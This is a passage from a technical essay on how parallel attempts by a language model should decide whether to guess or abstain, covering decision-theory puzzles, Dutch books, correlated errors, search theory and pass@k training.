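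### Attempts that are not exact copies

A service might run some attempts on a different version of the model, so those attempts behave similarly to the others but not identically. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still support the ex ante optimal policy in such cases if the agent has suitable beliefs about who it might be.

Their idea is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. The predictor may simulate the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it considers both equally likely, taking only the closed box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it and a 50% chance of giving up $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking only the closed box, which has an expected advantage of $499,500 over taking both.

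A less reliable predictor turns the problem into Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent decides once if the predictor fills the box at random, and twice if the predictor simulates it, once in the simulation and once in reality. If the agent gives these three possible decisions equal weight, its credence that it is the simulation is 1/3, and CDT still favors taking only the closed box.

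Cooper and colleagues extend this to anything whose policy depends on the agent's policy. If the dependence is differentiable, they can assign credences that make the best policy stable under CDT. If the dependence has jumps, there are cases where no reasonable credences do this. The result also requires the others' random choices to be independent of one another once their policies are fixed, so it may not apply to a service that gives all its attempts the same random draws.

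### Dutch books against each pairing

Philosophers often test a combination of beliefs and decision theory by looking for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In a fair test, the bookmaker can't use information that the agent lacks. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, the bookmaker can't offer a bet only on Monday, because Beauty could then infer the day from the offer.

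Conitzer reviews Hitchcock's Dutch book against CDT with the per-run credence. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a ticket that returns 20 if it landed heads. All the prices look fair to her if her credence in heads stays at 1/2. After heads, she wakes once, so she loses 15 on the Sunday ticket and gains 10 on the waking ticket, a net loss of 5. After tails, she wakes twice, so she gains 15 on the Sunday ticket but loses 10 on each of the two waking tickets, which is also a net loss of 5.

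EDT protects her because it leads her to refuse the second ticket. She assumes that after tails she would buy it on both days and lose 20, while after heads she would gain only 10.

The losses can be much larger for parallel attempts. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agreement that pays an agent $1.10 if it faces only one decision and costs it $1 otherwise. Suppose someone offers every attempt in the running example the same deal, paying 1.1 to an attempt that is alone and charging 1 to each attempt in a batch. An attempt that uses CDT and the per-run credence expects to gain 0.05, so it accepts. Each batch then loses 10 in total, and the average loss is 4.45 per run.

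EDT with the per-attempt credence is vulnerable in the opposite direction. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that returns 30 after heads, and at each waking pays 20 for one that returns 26 after tails. At a waking, she sees a 1/3 chance of losing 20 and a 2/3 chance of gaining 6 on each of the two days, so she accepts. Over all the tickets, she loses 5 after heads and 3 after tails. Zhang argues that this kind of vulnerability counts against thirders, because CDT, which would have protected them, is the wrong theory for the problem.

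According to Conitzer, Briggs proved in 2010 that the two remaining pairings are immune to Dutch books in a range of Sleeping Beauty problems. Let X be the payoff of a bet in a possible world and N the number of wakings there. EDT with the per-run credence multiplies the payoff by N, and CDT with the per-attempt credence multiplies the probability by N. Both therefore accept a bet exactly when the sum of probability × N × X over all possible worlds is positive. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

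Conitzer's own Dutch book drops that assumption. One version replaces the forgetful Beauty with two people, White and Black, who share a bank account and decide in the same way. Each wakes alone with probability 1/4, and both wake with probability 1/2. Neither can see whether the other is awake. Before they go to sleep, they pay a bookmaker 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if only one of them wakes. Each person who wakes can then pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if both are awake.

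If both accept everything they are offered, the account always loses 2. When one person wakes, it gains 22 on the first ticket and loses 24 on the second. When both wake, it loses 20 on the first and gains 9 twice on the second.

The first ticket is a good bet, with an expected gain of 1. Suppose White wakes and considers the second. She is 2/3 sure that Black is awake too, which is undisputed because White never wakes more than once. Under CDT, the ticket's expected return is 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than its price of 24, so she refuses. Under EDT, she assumes that Black would make the same choice. Buying then has a 2/3 chance of a joint gain of 18 and a 1/3 chance of losing 24, for an expected gain of 4, so she accepts, and so does Black.

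White goes wrong because she counts Black's purchases only in the cases where both are awake. Her policy also makes Black buy a ticket when Black wakes alone, and that ticket always loses. White leaves out this case because she knows she is awake. Parallel attempts would be in the same position if a service reworded the question for each one, because they would have different prompts but decide in very similar ways. EDT would then fail with either credence.

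An EDT agent could avoid the sure loss by denying that White's choice is evidence about Black's. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He accepts that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality for two people than for one. But the usual explanation, that rational people can fail to cooperate because they want different things, doesn't apply here, since White and Black want exactly the same thing.

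Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a set of losing bets for CDT with the per-attempt credence in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. Combined with Hitchcock's argument against CDT halfers, this leaves CDT open to losing bets with either credence. Korzukhin attributes the problem to CDT letting the value of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence a decision. Three Awakenings can illustrate this. If Beauty is certain that she presses the right button on all three days, she knows that she will never press it exactly twice. Yet the zero reward for pressing it exactly twice stops her from switching to the left button.

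*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* replies to this sort of argument. It discusses a game that matches each agent with another of the same kind, in which CDT agents lose $5 while EDT agents gain $5 on average. A CDT agent whose partner followed EDT would win $15 on average, and one whose partner follows CDT would lose even more by acting differently. On this view, CDT agents do badly because of their situation, here the partners they are given, as in Newcomb's problem, and each still makes the best choice available. This may show that an individual attempt is not irrational, but it does little to help a developer, whose parallel attempts are always copies of one another.

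### Choosing the policy in advance

The remaining option is to ask which policy would have been best before the run began, rather than what a single attempt should do. Decision theorists call this kind of approach *updateless* because the agent compares policies using its original probabilities, without revising them for the situation it finds itself in. It works out the best response to every prompt it might receive, then gives the response for the prompt it did receive.

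This avoids the failures above. The attempt counts every run once and every attempt within it once, so it can't leave out the factor of ten or include it twice. In the agreement trap, it compares a payoff of 0.50 with 0 and guesses. Because White includes the case in which Black wakes alone, White sees that the second ticket loses 3 on average and refuses it, but keeps the first.

The attempt can still use its evidence. A policy can set one guess rate for prompts that mention a test suite and another for chatty messages, and the best such policy already accounts for how common each kind of prompt is in lone runs and batches. The attempt also doesn't need a view on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which also doesn't use a credence, extends to agents that aren't identical. He presents it as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of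 rational choice.

The main objection is that an attempt, like the forgetful driver, may later see a reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein devised a test of this for a computer program that calculates the rational strategy for such a driver. The driver may either accept the program's answer or replace the program with one that always uses some other fixed probability. If the program is rational, the driver should presumably never want to replace it. But if the program's answer is the ex ante optimal plan, a driver who reaches an intersection would prefer some of the replacements.

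The same thing can happen in the running example if an attempt with the per-attempt credence can change the guess rate of every attempt in its position from 0.63 to 1. It would value the original policy at 0.64 and the new one at 0.76, so it would make the change, and the service's payoff would fall from 0.181 to 0.146 per run. The attempt overvalues the change because it weights a batch by the ten attempts in it and then counts the success of all ten as its own.

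In response to the driver's paradox, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver controls only his action at the present intersection, and that any coordination has to happen at the planning stage. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as strange to treat a change of mind as a one-off event when the same circumstances will produce the same reasoning later. They also reject Gilboa's proposal to model the driver as two independent agents, who could coordinate in ways that a single forgetful driver can't.

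Language models do have a planning stage, in which the developer can set a guess rate through training or instructions. An attempt without such guidance can still reason as the developer would, by working out which policy would earn the most if every attempt in its position followed it. It can then check that policy against the cut-off formula. The best policy must pass, but in cases like the agreement trap a worse policy can pass too.

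## Allowing for attempts that make the same mistakes

The 89% figure for a batch of ten holds only if the attempts' errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten attempts at the crashing program produce the same repair, and the batch is no more likely to be right than a single attempt.

### When all ten would give the same answer

The shared answer reaches the selector if at least one attempt guesses, and it is right with probability p. The batch term in the payoff becomes (1 − q)p[1 − (1 − g)ⁿ], which in the running example gives

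U(g) = −0.3g + 0.1[1 − (1 − g)¹⁰].

The best guess rate falls from 0.63 to 0.13, and the payoff at that rate falls from 0.181 to 0.036. A batch gains nothing from submissions after the first, so more guesses only add losses in lone runs. At a rate of 0.13, about 74% of batches still contain at least one guess.

If every attempt guesses, batches add 0.1 per run and lone runs subtract 0.3, so the service loses 0.2. Copies that can't randomize should therefore abstain, which earns 0. With independent errors they should guess, since always guessing earned 0.146. In general, always guessing earns 0.3 less than half the batch's chance of success, so it beats abstaining only if batches succeed more than 60% of the time.

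An attempt that reasons from its own point of view reaches a similar conclusion. The confidence it needs before guessing depends on S, the chance that no other attempt submits a right answer, given that its own is right. If all ten attempts have the same answer and the others always guess, S is zero. Its guess then adds nothing to a batch, so it needs 50% confidence, the same as in a lone run.

### Similar policies, hard questions and identical answers

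Attempts can follow the same policy without making the same mistakes. Ten people who toss identical coins follow the same procedure, but their results are independent. The earlier calculations already use the same guess rate for every attempt, so a shared policy is no reason to lower the 89%.

Suppose half of the questions on which the model is 20% confident are too difficult for it to solve, and it gets each of the others right on 40% of attempts. A single attempt is still right 20% of the time. Ten guesses at a question almost always include a right answer if the model can solve it and never do if it can't, so the batch succeeds about 50% of the time.

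The table extends this to other mixtures of solvable and hopeless questions. All figures are for the running example, with attempts at any given question assumed to be independent.

| Questions the model can solve | Accuracy on those | Ten guesses succeed | Best guess rate | Payoff at the best rate | Payoff if all guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 89% | 0.63 | 0.181 | 0.146 |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.090 | −0.052 |
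| 25% | 80% | 25% | 0.16 | 0.045 | −0.175 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.036 | −0.200 |

The bottom row matches the case where all ten attempts give the same answer. With a perfect selector, only the number of right answers matters, so ten identical wrong repairs are worth the same as ten different wrong repairs.

With other selectors, it matters whether the wrong answers are identical. In a majority vote, ten identical wrong answers look like strong agreement, but ten different ones don't. With automatic tests, repetition can be safer. If the tests accept 10% of wrong repairs, ten different wrong repairs have ten chances to pass, but ten copies of one wrong repair have only one. A batch of identical answers is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, the same as a single checked guess.

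### How far real attempts are from independent

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran each of four current models eight times on each of 50 simulated banking tasks. The table covers the 25 tasks in which the model also had to deal with a simulated colleague who could supply information or change the instructions. The last two columns are calculated as if every attempt had the same independent chance of passing.

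| Model | Attempts that passed | Tasks never passed in eight attempts | Tasks never passed if independent | Independent attempts that would do as well as eight real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With eight attempts at each task, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 56% of the tasks at least once, about as many as one or two independent attempts would have passed. Gemini and Grok had the same pass rate per attempt, but Gemini failed every attempt on twice as many tasks. A developer therefore can't work out the value of a batch of attempts from single-attempt accuracy alone.

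Successes also clustered by task. On the 25 tasks without a colleague, 55% of Sol's attempts passed. Independent attempts at that rate would all pass on fewer than 1% of tasks, but Sol passed eight of the 25 on every attempt.

Larger batches show the same pattern. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sampled 50 programs per task from four small open models on MBPP+, a set of 378 basic programming tasks. CodeLlama solved 46% of these tasks with one program. If each program independently had a 46% chance of solving any given task, 50 programs would almost certainly solve every task, but about 90 tasks remained unsolved. The other three models each left roughly 45 to 57 unsolved. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all.

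These comparisons probably overstate the problem for an attempt that is 20% confident. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and an attempt that can tell them apart will be more confident on the easy ones. Only differences in difficulty that it can't detect lower the 89%. Those undetected differences were large in Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, however. They tried 17 measures of uncertainty based on the model's output and checked how often each ranked a failing program as more uncertain than a passing one. The best measure for each model and benchmark was right between 60% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Larger models may judge their own work better.

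Variation in difficulty also slows the gains from adding attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 20%, three more attempts roughly halve the chance that they all fail. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that this chance falls much more slowly when success rates vary between questions and enough of them are close to zero. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵅ, where k is the number of attempts. For α = 0.2, halving the failure rate then takes 32 times as many attempts.

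A developer can estimate this variation from a few attempts per question. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) models a system's success rates across questions with one or more Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. On 3,600 science questions, the paper used five attempts per question to predict two measures of performance over 60 attempts. The average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when each question's observed success rate was treated as its true rate. A model that gets the same question right or wrong five times out of five may still get a different result on a later attempt.

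The same kind of curve can set a guess rate. For example, if the chance of a correct guess varies across questions according to a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, it averages 20% but is near 0 for many questions. At least one of ten guesses is then correct 46% of the time. The best guess rate in the running example is about 0.25 and earns 0.066, while always guessing loses 0.07. The method still assumes that attempts are independent once the question is fixed.

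### Questions out of reach and answers that repeat

When a batch fails, the model may have been unable to find the answer, or it may have kept choosing the same wrong one when a better alternative was available. Someone has to look at the wrong answers to tell which happened, because a list of passes and failures doesn't show it.

Rupawalla's banking tasks include clear cases of repeated mistakes. One task was to distribute $40,000 among partners. All eight attempts by Gemini and seven of the eight by Grok divided the money incorrectly, and all fifteen made the same payments, apparently because they left out a $275 receivable. A majority vote among Grok's attempts would have chosen this wrong division with seven of the eight votes. Opus and Sol divided the money correctly every time, so a batch that mixed models would have contained the right division.

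Mixing models doesn't always help. On a task about returned merchandise, 27 of the 32 attempts charged a customer twice for the same fees, including at least five by each model. In 23 of those cases, the customer ended up short by exactly $344.20. On another task, all 32 attempts failed the same check of how much the customer could afford to pay its suppliers.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has better examples of questions out of a model's reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes running GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that it had failed to solve in 32 runs. GPT-5 solved none of them. More attempts on those problems were evidently a poor use of money, whether or not the wrong answers varied.

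Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. According to the changelog for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revision in June 2026 corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in the fourth, and removed 12 more. When an answer key is wrong, every attempt that reasons correctly is marked wrong, so faulty problems make attempts look more dependent than they are.

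The limit also changes from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, and eight in total. Both runs must therefore have solved the same four problems. Independent runs with an equal chance on every problem would have shared less than one on average. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of the later GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of that tier.

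### Which answer to submit

If an attempt repeats a wrong answer even though it can think of others, it may do better to choose at random among its candidate answers. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, the first right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. For now, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the only aim is to deliver the right one.

A lone attempt should always name the first, which is right 60% of the time. If two parallel attempts do the same, they add nothing to each other. If each names the first with probability x, a perfect selector finds the right answer with probability

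0.6[1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.4(1 − x²).

The pair's success rate is highest at x = 0.6, where it reaches 76%. If the two attempts could agree to give different answers, they would always succeed.

Now suppose half of runs are lone runs and half are pairs. Raising x increases a lone run's chance of success at a constant rate of 0.2 and changes a pair's chance at a rate of 1.2 − 2x. These rates sum to zero at x = 0.7, which is the right value when the odds are even by runs. Counting attempts instead, the chance of being alone is 1/3, because each pair contains two attempts. An attempt that uses CDT with that credence also arrives at 0.7. If the odds are even by attempts, there are two lone runs for every pair, and the right value is 0.8.

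The same reasoning works for any number of answers and attempts. Let wᵢ be the probability that answer i is right, with only one right answer, and let xᵢ be the probability that an attempt submits it. In a batch of n with a perfect selector, at least one attempt submits answer i with probability 1 − (1 − xᵢ)ⁿ. The expected payoff per run is therefore the sum over all answers of

q xᵢ[wᵢ − (1 − wᵢ)c] + (1 − q)wᵢ[1 − (1 − xᵢ)ⁿ].

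Submitting answer i slightly more often changes this at the rate

q[wᵢ − (1 − wᵢ)c] + (1 − q)n wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Under the best policy, this rate is the same for every answer that an attempt sometimes submits. Otherwise, the attempt could gain by moving a little probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. The rate can't be higher for any answer that the attempt never submits. If the attempt sometimes abstains, the common rate is zero, because abstaining is worth zero.

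In the running example, the condition gives each answer its own probability of being submitted. An attempt should submit an answer with probability 0.125 if it is 20% likely to be right, and with probability 0.02 if it is 10% likely. It should never submit an answer that is less than 8.3% likely to be right.

Suppose the attempt has five possible repairs for the crashing program, each 20% likely to be right. It should submit each with probability 0.125, for a total guess rate of 0.63. This matches the solution for independent errors, because if ten attempts pick at random from five equally likely repairs, each is right 20% of the time independently of the others. If all ten instead pick the first repair on the list, their answers are identical, and the best guess rate is 0.13.

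Choosing at random between the five repairs raises the payoff from 0.036 to 0.181. It doesn't lower the payoff in a lone run, because all five are equally likely to be right. When one answer is clearly better than the others, variety does lower the payoff in lone runs, and the condition compares that loss with the gain in batches. The gain also depends on a selector that can recognize the right answer. In a majority vote, spreading guesses could stop the most likely answer from winning.

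### What search theory says about uncoordinated attempts

In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) study a closely related problem in which k identical searchers each choose one of several sites without knowing what the others choose. The group earns the value of every site that at least one searcher visits. If each site is a possible answer and its value is the probability that the answer is right, the problem describes a service that runs only batches.

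They prove that there is exactly one best common strategy. It makes wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹ equal for all the sites that players ever visit, as in the condition above when there are no lone runs. The probabilities are

xᵢ = 1 − α / wᵢ^(1/(k−1)),

where α makes them add up to 1. Players ignore any site whose value is too low. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two attempts should submit the first two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and never the third. Ten attempts should submit the third 26% of the time.

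If all players must follow the same strategy, the best one always earns more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what they could earn by dividing the sites among themselves. For example, if ten attempts each choose at random from ten equally likely answers, at least one finds the right answer 65% of the time, while ten attempts that each took a different answer would always find it.

Collet and Korman also ask what selfish players would do under different rules for sharing credit. If every visitor receives a site's full value, they all choose the most valuable site, and the group may earn only about 1/k of what it would with the best common strategy. The group does best under a harsher rule, which rewards a player only if no one else visits the same site. An attempt using CDT values its guess in a batch as this harsher rule would.

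With two attempts and two possible answers, the best strategy happens to be choosing each answer with the probability that it is correct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds similar matching in a different setting. Copies of an AI agent all face the same unknown conditions, where one action is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, and only copies that choose the right action reproduce. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies choose the first action, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the first action.

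The best mixture for a batch is different because only one attempt has to be right. With the same odds of 80 to 20, each of ten attempts should give the likelier answer only about 54% of the time. Brennan and colleagues' population puts more weight on the likelier action because it does better with more survivors.

*Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2015) covers searchers who can keep looking. An adversary hides a treasure in one of a long row of boxes, and each searcher opens one box at a time. The best speed-up for k searchers who can't coordinate is (k/4)(1 + 1/k)², compared with k for searchers who divide the boxes. Two searchers are only 1/8 faster than one, and ten are about three times as fast. But the search still works if some searchers fail, whereas a fixed division could leave the treasure in a box that nobody opens.

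The loss is smaller if the searchers know more about where to look. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) describes the best uncoordinated method when every searcher knows the probability for each box. If all boxes are equally likely, each searcher opens a random box that it has not tried. This takes about twice as long as a coordinated search.

### When searchers do not know how many they are

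An attempt doesn't know the size of its batch either. *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication* (Feinerman, Korman and colleagues, 2012) studies this problem with k identical searchers who leave a central point, as ants leave a nest, to find a treasure on a grid. If the treasure is at distance D, even perfectly coordinated searchers need time of the order of D + D²/k, because they need D steps to reach it and have about D² places to check between them.

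Searchers who know k, even only to within a constant factor, can match this limit up to a constant factor without communicating. Without any information about k, they can't keep the slowdown to a constant multiple of log k, though they can come close. They have to search near the nest in case there are few of them and farther away in case there are many, so some of their work is bound to overlap.

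*The ANTS Problem* (Feinerman and Korman, 2017) shows that giving k searchers about log log k bits of information, plus a constant, before they leave is both necessary and sufficient to match the limit up to a constant factor. Stating k exactly would take about log k bits, but the searchers only need its rough size. For 65,000 searchers, log log k is about 4.

These theorems cover search time and not the penalty for wrong answers, so they don't give a guess rate for the running example. But a rough count of the attempts also does little harm in the two-answer question. Ten attempts should each name the first answer about 51% of the time, and two should each name it 60% of the time. If two attempts wrongly used the figure for ten, their chance of success would fall only from 76% to 75%. If a lone attempt used it, its chance would fall from 60% to 50%. Mistaking a lone attempt for a batch therefore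 lowers the chance of success much more than misjudging the size of a batch.

### Right answers by luck

Repeated sampling can also succeed even if the model hasn't worked anything out. On a benchmark where many questions share the same few answers, a long enough list of guesses will often include the right one. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the gain from repeated sampling this could explain. Its baseline ignored the question and submitted the most common answers from the benchmark's training set, in order of frequency.

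On 128 competition mathematics problems, the thousand most common answers included the right one 73% of the time. A thousand samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct included it 97% of the time, and ten samples followed by 990 common answers included it 91% of the time. Most of the model's improvement over blind guessing therefore came from its first ten samples.

In Yona and colleagues' comparison, the weaker models, including every Pythia model, did worse than the baseline list of common answers. An earlier experiment had found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of the problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, but this increase may not reflect a large hidden ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the right final answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

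The list has one advantage over a model because it never repeats an answer, while a thousand samples from a model may contain far fewer than a thousand different answers. On factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list even overtook models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro once the number of guesses was large enough. Some kinds of question had few plausible answers and were very difficult for the models.

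A benchmark can count such lucky guesses because it has an answer key, which a user with a new question usually lacks. A lucky guess is less likely to pass when a selector checks the reasoning as well as the answer, as a proof checker does.

Most of these guesses would also be a bad idea in a service that includes lone runs. The thousand common answers had an average chance of about 0.07% each, and in the running example an attempt should never submit an answer with a chance below 8.3%.

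## How training sets the policy and the belief it implies

Much of a language model's tendency to guess or abstain can come from *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which the model attempts many questions, a grader scores the answers, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule then affects how often the model guesses, even if the model never calculates a credence or chooses between decision theories, and whether or not the developer considered if attempts would run alone or in parallel.

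### Scoring each attempt or the whole group

Developers usually sample several attempts at each training question. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), for example, used 16. If the grader scores each attempt separately, this sampling doesn't teach a model that failure has no consequences, even though the attempts look like a batch.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose ten attempts at the crashing program produce one right repair, five wrong ones and four abstentions. With the payoffs of the running example, a right repair scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so the average is −0.4. The right repair is 1.4 above average, each abstention is 0.4 above, and each wrong repair is 0.6 below. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely and wrong repairs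 less likely. The other attempts only provide a baseline for comparison, so a guess at 20% confidence scores −0.6 on average whether the software samples ten attempts or a thousand.

The grader can instead score the group as a whole. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) distinguishes maximizing the expected reward of a single response from maximizing the expected usefulness of a set of k responses. With a perfect selector, the ten attempts above score 1 together, because one of them is right. The grader can credit each attempt with the group's score minus what the other nine would have scored without it. The right repair then gets 1 and every other attempt gets 0. Wrong repairs aren't penalized, so training makes guessing more likely.

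Under binary grading, which takes no points off for errors, even an attempt scored alone does best to guess.

### Why group scoring favors hard questions

If each attempt at a question is right with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its slope in p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

When a developer trains for pass@k instead of pass@1, a question's effect on the model's weights is multiplied by k times the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. This is because any of the k attempts could become right, but each one matters only if the others fail.

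The weight depends on the selector. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives a weight for majority voting by assuming that the right answer wins if it gets a fixed number of votes. The table applies both formulas to groups of ten, with four votes needed to win under majority voting.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Weight for a lone answer | Weight for pass@10 | Weight for a vote |
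|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.1 | 0.0008 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0006 |

Training for pass@10 puts extra weight on questions that the model gets right less than about 23% of the time and almost ignores the ones it usually gets right. Training for a vote concentrates on questions where the right answer could either win or lose the vote.

The large weight on very hard questions is partly theoretical. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail. They then have identical scores, and the model learns nothing from the question. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model on mathematics problems that it almost never solved. Training for pass@k didn't make more of them solvable, and larger values of k did worse than k = 1. Showing the model the beginning of a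 human solution during training, so that some attempts succeeded, helped more.

### Estimating the slope from a few attempts

Because p is unknown, the software has to estimate the slope from the attempts it has. Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO), Walder and Karkhanis's method, samples n attempts and can train for any k up to n. A right attempt gets a reward of k/n. A wrong attempt gets k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a right one. Walder and Karkhanis prove that the resulting adjustments, added up over all n attempts, match the slope of pass@k on average.

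Suppose n is 16 and k is 4. If two attempts are right, each earns 0.25 and each wrong attempt earns 0.09. If eight are right, each still earns 0.25, but each wrong attempt earns 0.23. The gap between right and wrong shrinks from 0.16 to 0.02, so the model learns much more from a rare success than from a common one. With k = 1, the gap is 0.06 in both cases.

Walder and Karkhanis also use a toy problem that resembles the choice to guess. A policy picks a number at random around an adjustable target. A number from 0 to 1 earns its square as a reward, and anything above 1 earns nothing. When only the best of k picks counts, the optimal target moves closer to 1 as k grows. More picks then exceed 1, but at least one is likely to land just below it.

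The version of PKPO used in the language-model experiments gives every attempt a reward of zero or more. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows that this adds avoidable noise. The paper's method, MaxPO, subtracts a further quantity so that the rewards in each group add up to zero. This reduced the estimated noise by 77% on a small Llama model. MaxPO also outperformed PKPO when models had 256 attempts at each question, but ordinary GRPO remained competitive when they had very few.

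### When group training makes single answers worse

Training for several attempts often improves the best of them but makes a single answer worse. The table compares four experiments. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral-7B. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of lone runs at which the loss and the gain cancel out, assuming a perfect selector and no penalty.

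| Model and task | Trained for | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change with more attempts (points) | Break-even share of lone runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | pass@8 | −1.6 | +5.8 (pass@16) | 79% |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | pass@8 | −3.8 | +6.5 (pass@16) | 63% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | pass@64 | −2.3 | +7.8 (pass@64) | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | pass@8 | −2.4 | +1.7 (pass@8) | 41% |

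The figures for Qwen compare the model before and after training, while the other figures compare group training with ordinary training. The drop for Mistral is not much larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points.

A penalty for wrong answers makes the exchange less attractive. If the Qwen model always answers and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, each right answer it loses in a lone run lowers the payoff by 2 points instead of 1. The break-even share then falls from 41% to 26%.

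Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@1 to all questions sharing the same model parameters. On any single question, whatever raises pass@k also raises pass@1, because the weight k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ is never negative. But a change that helps on one question can hurt on another. Suppose an adjustment raises the chance of success on a hard question from 5% to 10% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 80%. Average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 45%. Average pass@10 rises from 70% to 83%, because at least one of ten attempts at the easy question still almost always succeeds.

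Barakat and colleagues found this kind of interference in real models. On one set of 550 math problems, adjustments that helped the 86 hardest tended to hurt average pass@1. The weights for pass@k made those 86 problems count for far more than the 464 easy ones. In the Qwen experiment, the directions that would most improve pass@1 and pass@8 were almost unrelated at first, with a cosine of 0.03. After 500 training steps, the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions partly opposed each other.

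Even on a single question, the guess rate that is best for a lone run can be bad for a batch. In the running example, raising the guess rate always lowers a lone run's payoff and always raises a batch's. The conflict doesn't appear under pass@1 because pass@1 doesn't penalize wrong answers.

Training for pass@k doesn't have to lower pass@1. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Chen, Qin and colleagues applied pass@k training to a model that had already gone through ordinary training. Its pass@k improved, and its pass@1 did not fall. Walder and Karkhanis avoided the drop by training for pass@8 and then switching to pass@1 after 1,500 steps. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a method that beat GRPO by about four points at both pass@1 and pass@32.

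Group training can even help single answers when ordinary training gets stuck. On a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, ordinary training left Gemma2-9B with a pass@1 of 2%, while training for pass@8 brought it to 27%. Ousherovitch and Tewari found that group training could either help or hurt single answers when they trained a model to design proteins. On one task, ordinary training settled on a mediocre kind of design, and group training produced better single designs as well as better groups. On another, group training improved the best of 32 designs but made the average design worse.

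None of the mathematics or programming experiments penalized wrong answers, so they show how group training affects accuracy but not how it would affect a model's willingness to abstain.

### Training one policy for both kinds of run

Suppose a developer trains the model on the mix in the running example. Half of the training runs have one attempt, which loses a point if it is wrong, and the other half are batches of ten attempts that a perfect selector scores as a group. If training follows the slope of the average payoff per run, U′(g), the guess rate settles at 0.63, because the payoff curve has only one peak.

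The same equation works backwards. Someone who knows p, c and n can observe a guess rate between 0 and 1 and work out the share of lone runs for which it would be best:

q / (1 − q) = np(1 − gp)ⁿ⁻¹ / L,

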